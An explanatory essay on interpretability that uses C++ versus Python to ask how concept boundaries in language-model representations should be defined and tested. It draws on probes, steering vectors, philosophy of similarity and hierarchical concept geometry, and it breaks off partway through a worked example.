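# What counts as one concept in a language model: testing concept boundaries against the model's representations

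## What it means to ask whether C++ and Python are one concept or two

Whether to group C++ and Python together depends on the task. An engineer building a filter to separate source code from ordinary prose can put them in one group, because both are source code. An engineer building a tool that picks a compiler needs two groups, because a C++ program needs a C++ compiler, while a Python program normally runs through an interpreter.

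The same choice comes up in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers often look inside a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, for something that stands for a concept, such as French, the past tense, or source code. They first have to decide which items belong to the concept. An *item* here is one thing to be grouped, such as a word, a sentence or, in this example, a program. A *concept boundary* separates the items in a concept from those outside it.

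### The basic terms

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and computes a long list of numbers for each. That list is the model's *representation* of the text at that token (many papers say *activation*), and researchers treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, computes 4,096 numbers for each token, so a Python program and a C++ program each give a set of points in the same 4,096-dimensional space.

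The model computes these numbers in stages called *layers*. Each layer adds its output to the list from the previous layer, so the same Python program has a different representation at each of Llama's 32 layers. The representations of C++ and Python may be far apart at one layer and close together at another.

A *concept vector* is a direction in this space that stands for a concept. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the representations of some C++ items and those of some Python items, then subtracting one average from the other. They can then measure how far a new program's representation lies along that direction. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its representations while it generates text.

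A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's representations. Given a few hundred programs labeled "C++" or "Python", a linear probe learns one weight for each number in the representation, and its accuracy on new programs indicates how easy the label is to recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that high accuracy does not mean the model uses the label.

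A *cluster* is a group of points that lie close together with sparser space around them. If C++ and Python programs form two clusters, there is a gap between them. If they form only one, a probe may still separate the C++ programs from the Python ones. *Separability* is how well two labelled sets can be told apart, whether or not there is a gap between them.

A *taxonomy* is a hierarchy of categories that people draw up in advance, with each category inside a broader one, such as Python inside programming languages. A common source is WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words by meaning. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses 957 related concepts from WordNet to study how a model represents such hierarchies.

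### Five working definitions of a concept

None of these terms defines a concept, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the literature lacks a precise one. They connect this to an old disagreement in philosophy over whether a concept is an abstract entity or the set of its instances. In practice, researchers use at least five definitions, and whether C++ and Python count as one concept or two depends on the definition.

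*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any factor in the output that can change while everything else stays the same. Formally, it is a hidden variable that the context influences and that influences what the model writes. Switching male⇒female turns "king" into "queen", and switching English⇒French turns "king" into "roi". These two concepts can vary independently, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian cannot, because the output cannot be in French and Russian at once.

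In code, the variable is the programming language, and C++ and Python are two of its values. The language can vary independently of the task (a program in either language can sort a list), but C++⇒Python and C++⇒Java constrain each other just as French and Russian do. Park and his co-authors use only variables with two values, for simplicity. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) allows any finite number of values, for concepts such as tense and topic. Under that definition, "programming language" would be a single concept, and C++ and Python would be values of it rather than separate concepts.

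*Beyond Individual Facts* (Burger, Hu and Le, 2024) treats a concept as **a collection of related inputs**, because it aims to find where a model stores knowledge about a subject. Its example is the American crow and the fish crow, which are two species in one genus. Statements about C++ and statements about Python would likewise form two collections at one level of a hierarchy and a single collection at the level above, so whether they count as one concept or two depends on the level someone chooses. To compare levels, the paper had to keep them from overlapping, so its vertebrate category excluded all facts about birds. A similar hierarchy for Python would need a "programming languages" category that excluded Python.

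Zhang and colleagues define a concept as nothing more than a set of data points. The C++ programs, the Python programs and the two together are therefore three equally good concepts, and the question is which of them has a counterpart in the model. The counterpart is the set of inputs that activate a unit, or several units together, in a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few learned parts). Units *detect* a concept if they are all active on every member, and *separate* it if, in addition, no other input activates all of them. A unit that is active on all source code therefore detects Python without separating it from C++.

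In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) treated concepts as clusters of word representations, so that no linguist had to choose them beforehand. They used BERT, an early language model from Google, to compute representations of about 210,000 words of news text in context, then grouped these into a tree and cut it into 1,000 clusters. Annotators examined 279 clusters and tried to say what the words in each had in common. Decimal numbers appeared in two neighbouring clusters, one of percentages and one of sums of money, although the standard part-of-speech tags put all numbers in one class.

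But the researchers chose the figure of 1,000. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still make sense if merged with their siblings in the tree. So if C++ and Python were sibling clusters, whether they counted as one concept or two would depend on how finely the tree was cut, and people could quite possibly find a sensible name for either result.

Most steering defines a concept as a direction in the model's representation space. Barez and colleagues describe the underlying hypothesis that adding the direction to a representation, or subtracting it, shifts the model's behaviour accordingly, and that the representation's position along the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. They list counterexamples and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. C++ and Python are at the same end of a direction from prose to code,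 but at opposite ends of a direction from Python to C++. Both directions can exist in the same space, so finding one does not rule out the other.

Zhang and colleagues object that a direction by itself does not specify a concept, because in practice researchers interpret it by looking at the examples that score highest on it. That seems right, and it means the interpretation again depends on the choice of examples. The word *feature*, which many papers use for the internal counterpart of a concept, also has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder entries and parts of circuits, and attributes these different uses to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

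### Meaning, representation and purpose

Some of the confusion arises because the question "Are C++ and Python one concept?" can be about what people mean by the words, what the model represents, or which grouping is useful for a given purpose. Evidence about one of these often does not settle the others.

Evidence about meaning comes from dictionaries, taxonomies and human judges. Any programmer will agree that C++ and Python are both programming languages and that they are different languages, so usage supports treating them as one concept or as two. Researchers also differ on how much human understanding should count. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms people can understand, of a pattern the model has learned. Barez and colleagues require only a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts,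 and they allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms.

We have to measure what the model represents, and the result can differ from usage, as it did with BERT and the decimal numbers. The result also needs careful interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that carries the information, and its *content*, what the information is about. If programs form two clusters in the model's internal states, that shows a difference in vehicles. Their contents might be "C++" and "Python", or they might be "many semicolons" and "few semicolons", and the gap between the clusters would look the same.

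The surrounding text can change the measurement too. *Context Is King* (2026) found that in Gemma and Qwen models, the same tokens formed a cycle or a branching tree depending on a rule in the prompt. When the rule conflicted with a strong habit from training, the representations in the capable models matched the structure in the prompt (a similarity of 0.6 to 0.9) and hardly matched the habitual one. In smaller models the effect weakened or reversed. If representations of programs also depend on the prompt in this way, a finding about C++ and Python holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it.

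We cannot determine which grouping a purpose requires by measuring the model. If C++ and Python programs shared one cluster at some layer, the compiler tool would still have to tell them apart. Its builder would have learned only that this layer has no gap between the two languages for the tool to use.

An experiment should therefore test a *boundary claim*, a statement that two sets of items are one concept or two for a stated purpose, model, layer and kind of text. For example, an experiment could count against the claim that, for choosing how to run a program, complete C++ files and complete Python files are two concepts at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The claim "C++ and Python are different concepts" is too loose to test because it leaves out the purpose, model, layer and kind of text.

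### How a boundary carries over into what researchers build

Two studies from March 2026 both built concept vectors by subtracting averages, and both included Llama 3.1 8B among their models. C++ and Python work as two concepts in one study and more or less as one in the other.

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tried to control which language a model writes. They derived a vector by contrasting Python prompts with C++ prompts, using a benchmark of 162 programming problems, and added it to the model's representations while the model answered prompts that named no language. The three models they tested nearly always wrote Python without the vector. Adding it shifted their output substantially towards the target language, though less strongly and less evenly in Llama than in the other two.

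In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) computed a security vector for each of Python, C/C++ and Java by contrasting vulnerable code with a corrected version of the same code. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Across five models, the similarity between the Python and C/C++ security vectors was between 0.85 and 0.95, while the similarity between the Python security vector and a vector for functionally correct Python code was between 0.02 and 0.44. The researchers then used the Python security vector for all their steering, including on C/C++ tasks.

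A rough piece of algebra accounts for the difference. Suppose that the representation of a program is a sum of parts:

representation ≈ language + security + everything else

Subtracting the average representation of vulnerable Python from that of secure Python cancels the language part, because it is the same in both. The remaining vector represents security and should look much the same whichever language the examples were in. Subtracting the average for Python from the average for C++ over the same set of tasks leaves the language part instead. The contrast in the examples therefore determined which distinction each vector captured.

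Llama may therefore distinguish C++ from Python despite the high cosine, and the steering results on the same model suggest that it does. The cancellation is also imperfect. Wendlinger and colleagues attribute the leftover differences to noise in the extraction, but the Python and Java security vectors in Llama 3.1 had a cosine of only 0.58, and noise may not explain a difference that large.

Probes inherit their boundaries in the same way. Suppose a probe for "code" is trained with only Python as positive examples and only prose as negative examples. It may have learned something common to all source code, or it may have learned Python's indentation and keywords. Testing it on more Python and prose will not show which, but testing it on C++ might. Probes can also learn accidental correlations. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French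 could learn that too.

The question matters more when someone tries to remove a capability. One method fits a probe to examples and subtracts the component along the probe's direction from every representation. The method targets whatever difference the examples contrast. If a team wanted to stop a model from writing malicious code but used only Python examples, the model could still be able to write it in C++. Trying to remove only C++ by contrasting it with prose could damage Python too. Barez and colleagues warn that even with well-chosen examples, erasure can leave some of the information behind or disturb other concepts.

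### The steps of the test

1. State the purpose, and name the two sets of items.
2. Take a candidate boundary from a taxonomy, or from the model's own clusters and features.
3. Choose the examples, the layer and the distance measure before looking at any results. This completes the boundary claim.
4. Test whether the representations form one cluster or two, and compare the measured difference with the differences that appear after shuffling the labels (a *permutation test*).
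5. Repeat the test under a different task or context.
6. Change the representations and see what happens to the output (an *intervention*), to check whether the model uses the boundary.
7. Report the result for that purpose, model, layer and kind of text.

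## Stating the purpose: why similarity alone does not fix a boundary

We need to state a purpose to decide whether C++ and Python are one concept or two, even if we can measure how alike they are. Two things are alike only in some respect, and someone has to choose which. Philosophers and psychologists worked through this problem for human concepts, and most of their arguments carry over to a language model.

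### Four accounts of a concept and its boundary

Psychologists have proposed four main kinds of information that people might use to decide what falls under a concept. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) reviews the evidence for each.

On the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried, eligible, male human. Such a definition gives a sharp boundary, but satisfying definitions are hard to find for all but a few concepts, and experiments suggest that people don't sort things by them. Even an official standard may not be enough to tell from a file alone which programming language it is in. C++ has a standard, and a compiler either accepts a file or rejects it, but many short C programs are also valid C++.

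Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people categorize things using a prototype, a set of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other typical properties of birds to count as one. People sort such atypical members more slowly and less accurately. The boundary between two categories lies where an item stops resembling one prototype more than the other. Researchers draw this kind of boundary when they compute one average for a model's representations of C++ programs and another for Python programs, then assign each new program to the nearer average.

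People may also store individual examples, or exemplars, such as one metal spoon and one wooden spoon, and compare new things with those. A boundary based on exemplars can include unusual cases. For example, a C++ program written almost entirely in macros might be far from the average C++ program but close to a stored one that is also full of macros.

The fourth account came out of research on children, who reliably say that a skunk altered to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. They seem to assume that something inside the animal causes its appearance and makes it what it is. On this account, a concept's boundary depends on a theory about causes. Similarly, a Python program with a semicolon after every statement would look a little more like C++, but a Python interpreter would still run it.

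According to Shea, the evidence now favours the view that people use a mixture of prototypes, exemplars and theories, and use different ones on different occasions even for the same subject. We should therefore not expect human judgement to supply a single boundary to look for in a model.

Rosch also studied which level of a hierarchy people prefer. They usually call something a chair rather than furniture or a desk chair, and she called this middle level the *basic level*. Pieces of furniture share few properties, chairs share many, and desk chairs share only a few more. For programs, the basic level is probably the programming language. That describes how people normally talk, but a filter for source code needs a coarser level. A tool that checks whether a script will run on an old server needs a finer one, because Python 2 and Python 3 are not fully compatible.

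In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin asked what makes a category *coherent*, meaning that its members seem to belong together. They argued that similarity alone cannot explain this, because any two things share endlessly many properties. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on. They proposed that people's theories about the world select the properties that matter. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes their conclusion that similarity is at least as much a consequence of coherence as a cause of it.

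### Goodman's argument and the psychologists' reply

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made the same complaint more forcefully. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he considered several meanings of "similar" and found that none worked. Requiring at least one shared property makes everything similar to everything, while requiring all properties to be shared makes nothing similar to anything else. Counting shared properties does not help, because any two things share as many properties as any other two, as a calculation below shows. The remaining option is to count only the important properties, but which ones are important depends on the context.

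His example is luggage at an airport. A bystander may compare the bags by shape, size and colour, but the pilot cares more about weight, and the passengers about who owns each bag and where it is going. So which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. He also imagines three glasses, two holding colourless liquid and one holding red. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye. A thirsty person should group the red liquid with the water.

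Goodman argued that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that C++ and Rust are similar in having compilers is just to say that both have compilers. He concluded that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled".

Measurement does not obviously solve this problem. Musical pitches can be ordered by frequency, but Goodman asks whether middle C is not more like the C an octave above it than like a note closer in frequency. He allowed that a laboratory can adopt a standard measure, but he thought this creates a standard of similarity rather than uncovering one that already existed. The same seems true of the cosine similarity between two representations, which is exact and repeatable but is one of several measures we could choose.

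Medin and colleagues took the criticism seriously, and much of the evidence they collected supports it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The natural split was between communist and non-communist countries when Poland was on the list, but geographical when Norway was.

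Lawrence Barsalou found a similar effect when he named a purpose. People judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when he told them to think about pets. He also studied *ad hoc categories*, which people put together for the occasion. Shea cites his example of things to sell at a garage sale. A lamp, a bicycle and a box of records have little in common apart from the plan to sell them. Similarly, the category "programs that will run on this laptop without installing anything" may well include a Python script and a compiled C++ program but leave out another Python script that needs a missing library. The category is useful, but there is little reason to expect a model to have a cluster for it.

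Still, Medin and colleagues did not abandon similarity. The judgements about Austria shifted, but people's groupings of the countries predicted how. Medin and colleagues also objected that Goodman treated similarity as depending on one property at a time, whereas people usually combine many, and the rule for combining them affects the result. Because similarity usually involves many properties, it can be useful to call two things similar without saying how. This invites the listener to expect shared properties that nobody has found yet.

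I find no need to choose a winner between them for the purpose of testing a model.

Both sides accept that a judgement of similarity depends on which properties are compared and how much weight each one gets. An experimenter has to choose these before the result can be interpreted.

### Four languages and the ugly duckling theorem

The calculation behind Goodman's point about counting is called the *ugly duckling theorem*, a name Satosi Watanabe gave it in 1969 after Hans Christian Andersen's story. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, if similarity is a matter of counting shared properties, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

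Four programming languages are enough to see how it works. The table describes their normal use.

| Language | Compiled to machine code before running | Manual memory management | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| Rust | yes | no | no |
| Python | no | no | yes |

Suppose that any grouping of the four counts as a property. Each language is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groupings, including the empty one and the one that holds all four. To find how many contain both C++ and Python, put those two in and decide about the others. C can be in or out, and so can Rust, so there are 2 × 2 = 4:

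- C++ and Python
- C++, Python and C
- C++, Python and Rust
- all four

The same reasoning gives 4 for C++ and C, and for every other pair. Each pair has 4 groupings that contain only its first member, 4 that contain only its second, and 4 that contain neither. With *n* items, any two appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² groupings. By this count, C++ is as similar to Python as it is to C.

The three columns of the table are enough to define all 16 groupings. "Compiled, with classes" picks out C++ alone. "Compiled, with manual memory management and no classes" picks out C, "compiled, without manual memory management" picks out Rust, and "not compiled" picks out Python. Joining these descriptions with "or" gives any group. So anyone who accepts the three columns as real properties, and lets "and", "or" and "not" combine them, cannot object that most of the groupings are not real properties.

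Counting only the simple properties does not solve the problem, because which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary. On the three original columns, C++ agrees with C twice and with Python once, so C looks closer. Suppose we replace the memory column with one for whether a language has an odd number of the three properties. C++ has three, Rust and Python have one each, and C has two. The new table holds the same information, since the memory column can be worked out from the other columns. But now C++ agrees with Python twice (on classes and on oddness) and with C only once (on compilation). Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, put his theorem in the same family as Goodman's "grue", an artificial colour word that covers green things examined before some date and blue things otherwise. Both show how conclusions can depend on the terms used to describe the facts.

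Blumson considers whether philosophers can exclude silly properties such as oddness. He argues that several attempts fail because they exclude too much. For example, if only the most specific properties count ("is C++", "is Python"), no two different languages share any, so every pair is again equally similar, with a similarity of zero.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and give them different weights. A property formed with "and" weighs at least as much as each of its parts, and one formed with "or" weighs no more than any of its parts. This allows oddness a low weight, since it lumps together several unlike combinations, but it does not settle how the weights of compilation, memory and classes compare. Blumson also leaves open whether the weights measure importance to someone, as Goodman thought, or how natural a property is in itself, as the philosopher David Lewis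 thought.

Take the three columns again, and add up the weights of those on which two languages agree:

- C++ and C: compilation + memory
- C++ and Rust: compilation
- C++ and Python: classes

C++ is more similar to Python than to C exactly when classes weigh more than compilation and memory together. Someone looking for memory leaks would weight memory heavily and group C++ with C, while someone building a tool that draws class hierarchies would weight classes heavily and group C++ with Python.

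Similarity also depends on the rule for combining properties. This sum adds their contributions, but Medin and colleagues cite evidence that people multiply them. Suppose each difference between two languages halves their similarity. C++ and C differ only on classes, so their similarity is 0.5. C++ and Python differ on compilation and memory, so theirs is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the task draws attention to classes, and a difference there multiplies similarity by 0.1 instead, the similarity of C++ and C drops to 0.1 and Python becomes closer to C++ than C is.

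A language model's representations do make some programs more similar than others, because some differences between programs move the points a long way and others hardly move them. Distance in the space therefore weights some properties above others, but those weights come from training, mostly on predicting text, and need not match what the engineer cares about. A probe can also group programs regardless of those weights. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 4,097 points in every possible way, unless the points are in some special arrangement. A linear probe trained on one program in each of the four languages could therefore fit any of the 16 groupings perfectly, which is one reason to test probes on programs outside their training data.

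### Why one tree cannot hold every grouping

The table also shows why a single hierarchy cannot serve all purposes. C++ belongs with C and Rust when languages are grouped by compilation, with C when they are grouped by manual memory management, and with Python when they are grouped by classes. Psychologists call this *cross-classification*, the sorting of the same items into several overlapping sets of categories.

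In a tree, two groups either share no members or one contains the other. The memory group {C++, C} lies inside the compilation group {C++, C, Rust}, so one tree can hold both. The class group {C++, Python} shares C++ with the memory group, but neither contains the other, so a tree can hold both only if C++ appears in it twice.

Finding C++ beside C in a tree of languages does not show that C++ and Python have nothing in common worth representing, because a single tree cannot show both groupings. An algorithm that arranges a model's representations in a single tree has the same limitation, whatever the representations contain. The representation space itself can accommodate both groupings, since compilation, memory management and classes could each have their own direction in it, and a program could have a position along all three.

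### Natural kinds, convex regions and natural abstractions

Some philosophers and researchers think this makes boundaries sound more arbitrary than they are. Chemists did not choose the boundary between gold and lead to suit a purpose. Different people, and perhaps different machines, also seem to arrive at many of the same categories.

The philosopher W. V. Quine agreed with much of Goodman's argument. Quine (1969) pointed out that any combination of things forms a set, so counting the sets that two things share cannot define their similarity. But he thought that people and animals are born with a standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without such a standard, no creature could ever form a habit, because everything would be equally like everything else.

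He suggested that natural selection produced this sense of similarity, insofar as it fits regularities in nature. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints, he adds that people's standards of similarity change and multiply as they mature, and that science eventually replaces them with standards based on its theories. This explains how creatures start with weights they didn't choose, but those weights don't stay fixed for life. It is also unclear whether evolution prepared anyone to compare programming languages.

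A *natural kind* is a category that supposedly exists in nature, whether or not anyone finds it useful. John Stuart Mill contrasted white things, which may have nothing in common but their whiteness, with phosphorus, about which chemists keep discovering new shared properties. Although people invented Python, it meets that standard fairly well, because knowing that a file is in Python lets a programmer predict how it marks blocks of code, what will run it and which libraries it can import. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that many social kinds, and kinds defined by a cluster of properties, can be treated like natural kinds when they matter for explanation or prediction. Programming languages seem to meet that condition.

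That rules out many groupings. A set containing C, Python and a shopping list supports almost no predictions. But "Python", "programming language" and "language with manual memory management" each support many, so several overlapping kinds remain. Even standard examples of kinds, such as species, can have unclear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a long dispute over how to assign organisms to species, which is hard partly because species evolve and it is unclear when a new one has begun. C++ has a similar history. It grew out of an extension of C called "C with Classes", and there is no natural point at which it became a separate language.

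Peter Gärdenfors offered a geometrical answer, which is attractive here because a model's representations are points in a space. Blumson quotes him rejecting the idea of counting shared properties altogether, and Gärdenfors instead treats a natural property as a *convex region* of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If each category has a prototype, and each point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, the regions are always convex under ordinary straight-line distance.

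Convexity excludes groups made of scattered patches, but the boundaries between regions still depend on how much each dimension counts. Suppose one axis measures manual memory management and the other measures the use of classes, with a C prototype at (1, 0) and a Python prototype at (0, 1). A C++ program at (0.8, 0.7) has a squared distance of 0.53 from C and 0.73 from Python, so it is closer to C and falls in C's region. Doubling the length of the class axis changes these distances to 2.00 and 1.00, which puts the same program in Python's region. Gärdenfors accepted that context can rescale the axes in this way, so boundaries in his theory still depend on context, though the theory makes that dependence precise.

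Convexity is also an easy test to pass in a language model. Each side of a flat boundary is convex, so whenever a linear probe separates C++ from Python, both languages lie in convex regions. If the union of those regions is convex, "C++ or Python" passes the test too.

The most ambitious of these replies is AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a wide range of learners, human or artificial, will settle on roughly the same high-level categories because the structure of the world makes those categories efficient. For example, someone forecasting how a gas will behave can ignore the position of each molecule and track temperature and pressure instead, and almost any good forecaster would end up doing so.

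*Condensation*, a related mathematical theory that Eisenstat published in 2025, shows how data might favour some concepts over others. Suppose a coin toss picks C++ or Python, and each of three tokens is then one of two equally likely words from that language. The two languages have no words in common. Identifying a token takes two bits, one for the language and one for the word. Storing two tokens separately takes four bits, but they contain only three bits of information, because both repeat the language. Storing the language once, as information shared by all the tokens, removes the repetition. Eisenstat proved that any two descriptions that are efficient enough in this sense must place roughly the same information at roughly the same level of sharing.

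This answers the view that any grouping is as good as another. In the example, a good description has to keep track of the language but not of the silly groupings. The result still depends on what counts as a single observation, such as a token, a line or a whole file. It also identifies the shared information but doesn't determine how to divide it up. If prose were a third possibility, the shared information would be whether the text is prose, C++ or Python. One person could describe that as three concepts, and another as prose and a concept of code with two varieties. Both descriptions would contain the same information.

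The evidence on whether learners converge is mixed. Shea notes that language models trained on text may in some cases reflect structure in the world, such as the visual relations between colours, and that their success makes it more plausible that patterns of word meaning are widely shared. But Medin and colleagues describe a study in which beginners sorted physics problems by their surface features, while experts sorted the same problems by the underlying principles. The hypothesis may therefore hold best for learners who know a subject well and need it for similar purposes.

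The world and the training data support a fairly small number of groupings better than the rest, which makes the most extreme relativism hard to believe. They don't determine one boundary between C++ and Python that is right for every purpose, so we have to choose among those groupings by purpose. Once the purpose is fixed, a grouping can be wrong, as when someone looking for memory leaks groups C++ with Python.

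### Writing the boundary claim

A claim about a model should include the researcher's purpose because the purpose determines which programs to collect, which differences between them to keep and which to hold constant, and what a gap between two groups would be evidence of. The same program in the same prompt produces the same representation whatever the researcher has in mind, but including the purpose in the prompt may change the representation.

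Here is a bad boundary claim:

> Llama 3.1 8B has separate concepts of C++ and Python.

The claim that a particular model has separate concepts for C++ and Python leaves out the purpose, the layer and the kind of text. A researcher could try every layer until one gave the desired answer, and the claim could be about whole files, single lines or the words "C++" and "Python" in a news article. Without a stated purpose, even a difference between the representations caused by semicolons would confirm the claim.

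Here is a better one:

> C++ functions and Python functions are two concepts at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B when the purpose is to decide whether to run a memory-leak checker on a function. This applies to standalone functions that solve the same tasks, with comments removed.

The purpose specifies a decision that someone has to make, and memory management is the property that matters for that decision. The description of the text holds other properties constant. If the C++ functions came from game engines and the Python functions from data analysis, the representations might separate by subject. Comments could also reveal the language by naming it.

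Stating the purpose also gives the researcher more to check. C++ and Python differ in both compilation and memory management, so a gap between them could reflect either. Testing Rust functions can help distinguish these explanations. They should fall with Python if the layer separates languages by manual memory management, and with C++ if it separates them by compilation. Rust and C++ also both use braces and semicolons, so finding them together could instead reflect punctuation. C functions should fall with C++ under all three explanations, and if they don't, something else is probably producing the gap.

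The researcher should write all this down before looking at the representations. Four languages can be split into two groups in seven ways, and an inventive programmer could think of a use for most of them, so a researcher who chooses the purpose afterwards can find one to fit almost any result.

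## Taking a boundary from a taxonomy

A taxonomy is the quickest source of a candidate boundary because someone has already sorted things into categories. A researcher can take "mammal" and "bird" from WordNet and check whether a model's representations follow the same division. For code, a taxonomy might put Python 2 and Python 3 under Python, Python and C++ under programming languages, and programming languages under formal languages.

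Researchers who take categories from a taxonomy also accept the choices its makers made. WordNet groups synonyms into sets called *synsets* and places each synset under a broader one, so "dog" comes under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". When Park and colleagues looked below "animal", they found "chordate", "aquatic vertebrate" and "invertebrate" where most people would expect fish and insects. They had ChatGPT write more familiar lists for their illustrations and kept WordNet for the large test. Some synsets have more than one parent, and the researchers used only one parent for each.

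### From a list of words to a vector

Park and colleagues treat a category as the set of tokens that belong to it. The set for "mammal" contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One category is *subordinate* to another if all its tokens also belong to the other, as "mammal" is to "animal".

The C++ set might contain "nullptr" and "cout", and the Python set might contain "elif" and "def". Both sets lie inside a larger set for source code. But "for", "while" and "return" belong to both languages, so the two sets overlap far more than the mammal and bird sets.

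The next step is to turn each set into a vector. The last layer of a language model holds one vector, called the *unembedding vector*, for every token the model can output. To score a possible next token, the model takes the dot product of that token's unembedding vector and the model's representation of the text so far. A higher score means a higher probability. Gemma 2B, the small Google model used in the main experiments, has about 256,000 tokens, and each unembedding vector has 2,048 numbers.

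These vectors spread much further in some directions than in others, which distorts the angles between them. The researchers therefore *whiten* them:

g(y) = Cov^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − mean)

Here γ(y) is the original vector of token y, and the mean and covariance are computed over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the token vectors vary equally in every direction. The model's output probabilities stay the same as long as the text's representation undergoes the matching inverse transformation. The right angles described below disappear when the researchers subtract the mean but skip the whitening.

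To find the vector for "mammal", they look for a direction along which the mammal words have a high average and vary little. They then set the vector's length equal to that average.

In the ideal case, every mammal word has the same dot product with the mammal vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. "Cat" is then exactly as much a mammal as "dog". If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", pushing the model towards mammals would also push it towards dogs over cats. The ideal case therefore excludes the differences between typical and untypical members that Rosch found in human categories, although Park and colleagues expect real vectors to fit it only approximately.

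Their main theorem is that a parent concept's vector must be at right angles to the difference between a child's vector and the parent's. For example, adding the animal vector to the model's representation should make animal words more likely without changing the balance between mammals and other animals. The difference *mammal − animal* is the direction that changes that balance, so if the animal vector had any component along it, adding the animal vector would change the balance too.

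With three invented numbers per vector, the structure looks like this:

- source code = (3, 0, 0)
- C++ = (3, 2, 0)
- Python = (3, 0, 2)

Each child vector is its parent vector plus a component of its own. The difference between C++ and source code is (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to source code, (3, 0, 0), because their dot product is zero. The difference between C++ and Python, (0, 2, −2), is also at right angles to source code. Both languages have 3 as their first coordinate, so their cosine similarity is 9/13, or about 0.69.

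### The test on 957 categories

Park and colleagues kept every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. That left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. A single programming language has only a few names, so it could not have qualified.

They built each category's vector from 70% of its words, then measured the other 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the held-out words dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that most of the categories have a counterpart in the last layer, since each category's vector also fits words that were not used to build it. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B.

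They also added a vector to the model's representation. The table gives the average resulting change in the log odds between words on the two sides of a contrast.

| Vector added | Change in its own contrast | Contrast below it in the hierarchy | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 |

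A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is almost zero, but the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.22, so for many pairs the odds still shift by a factor of about three, up or down.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than they look. The change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. The table therefore describes the arithmetic of the last step before the output, and earlier layers play no part in it. The researchers also built the added vectors from all the words in each category, including the ones they then measured.

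### The same geometry from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the published code on categories that should not have produced right angles. One set consisted of emotions such as joy and sadness, and another deliberately grouped unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots showed the same right angles as the plots for animals, and so did plots made with random unembedding vectors from an untrained model.

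They give a small example to explain why. Suppose a model has six tokens, a to f, and represents them in six dimensions. Whitening can then put all six vectors at right angles to one another, and we can scale each to length 1. We then make up a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

The vector for a category is the average of its tokens:

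- blegg = (a + b + c)/3
- lant = a
- blegg · lant = 1/3
- blegg · blegg = (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1/3
- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

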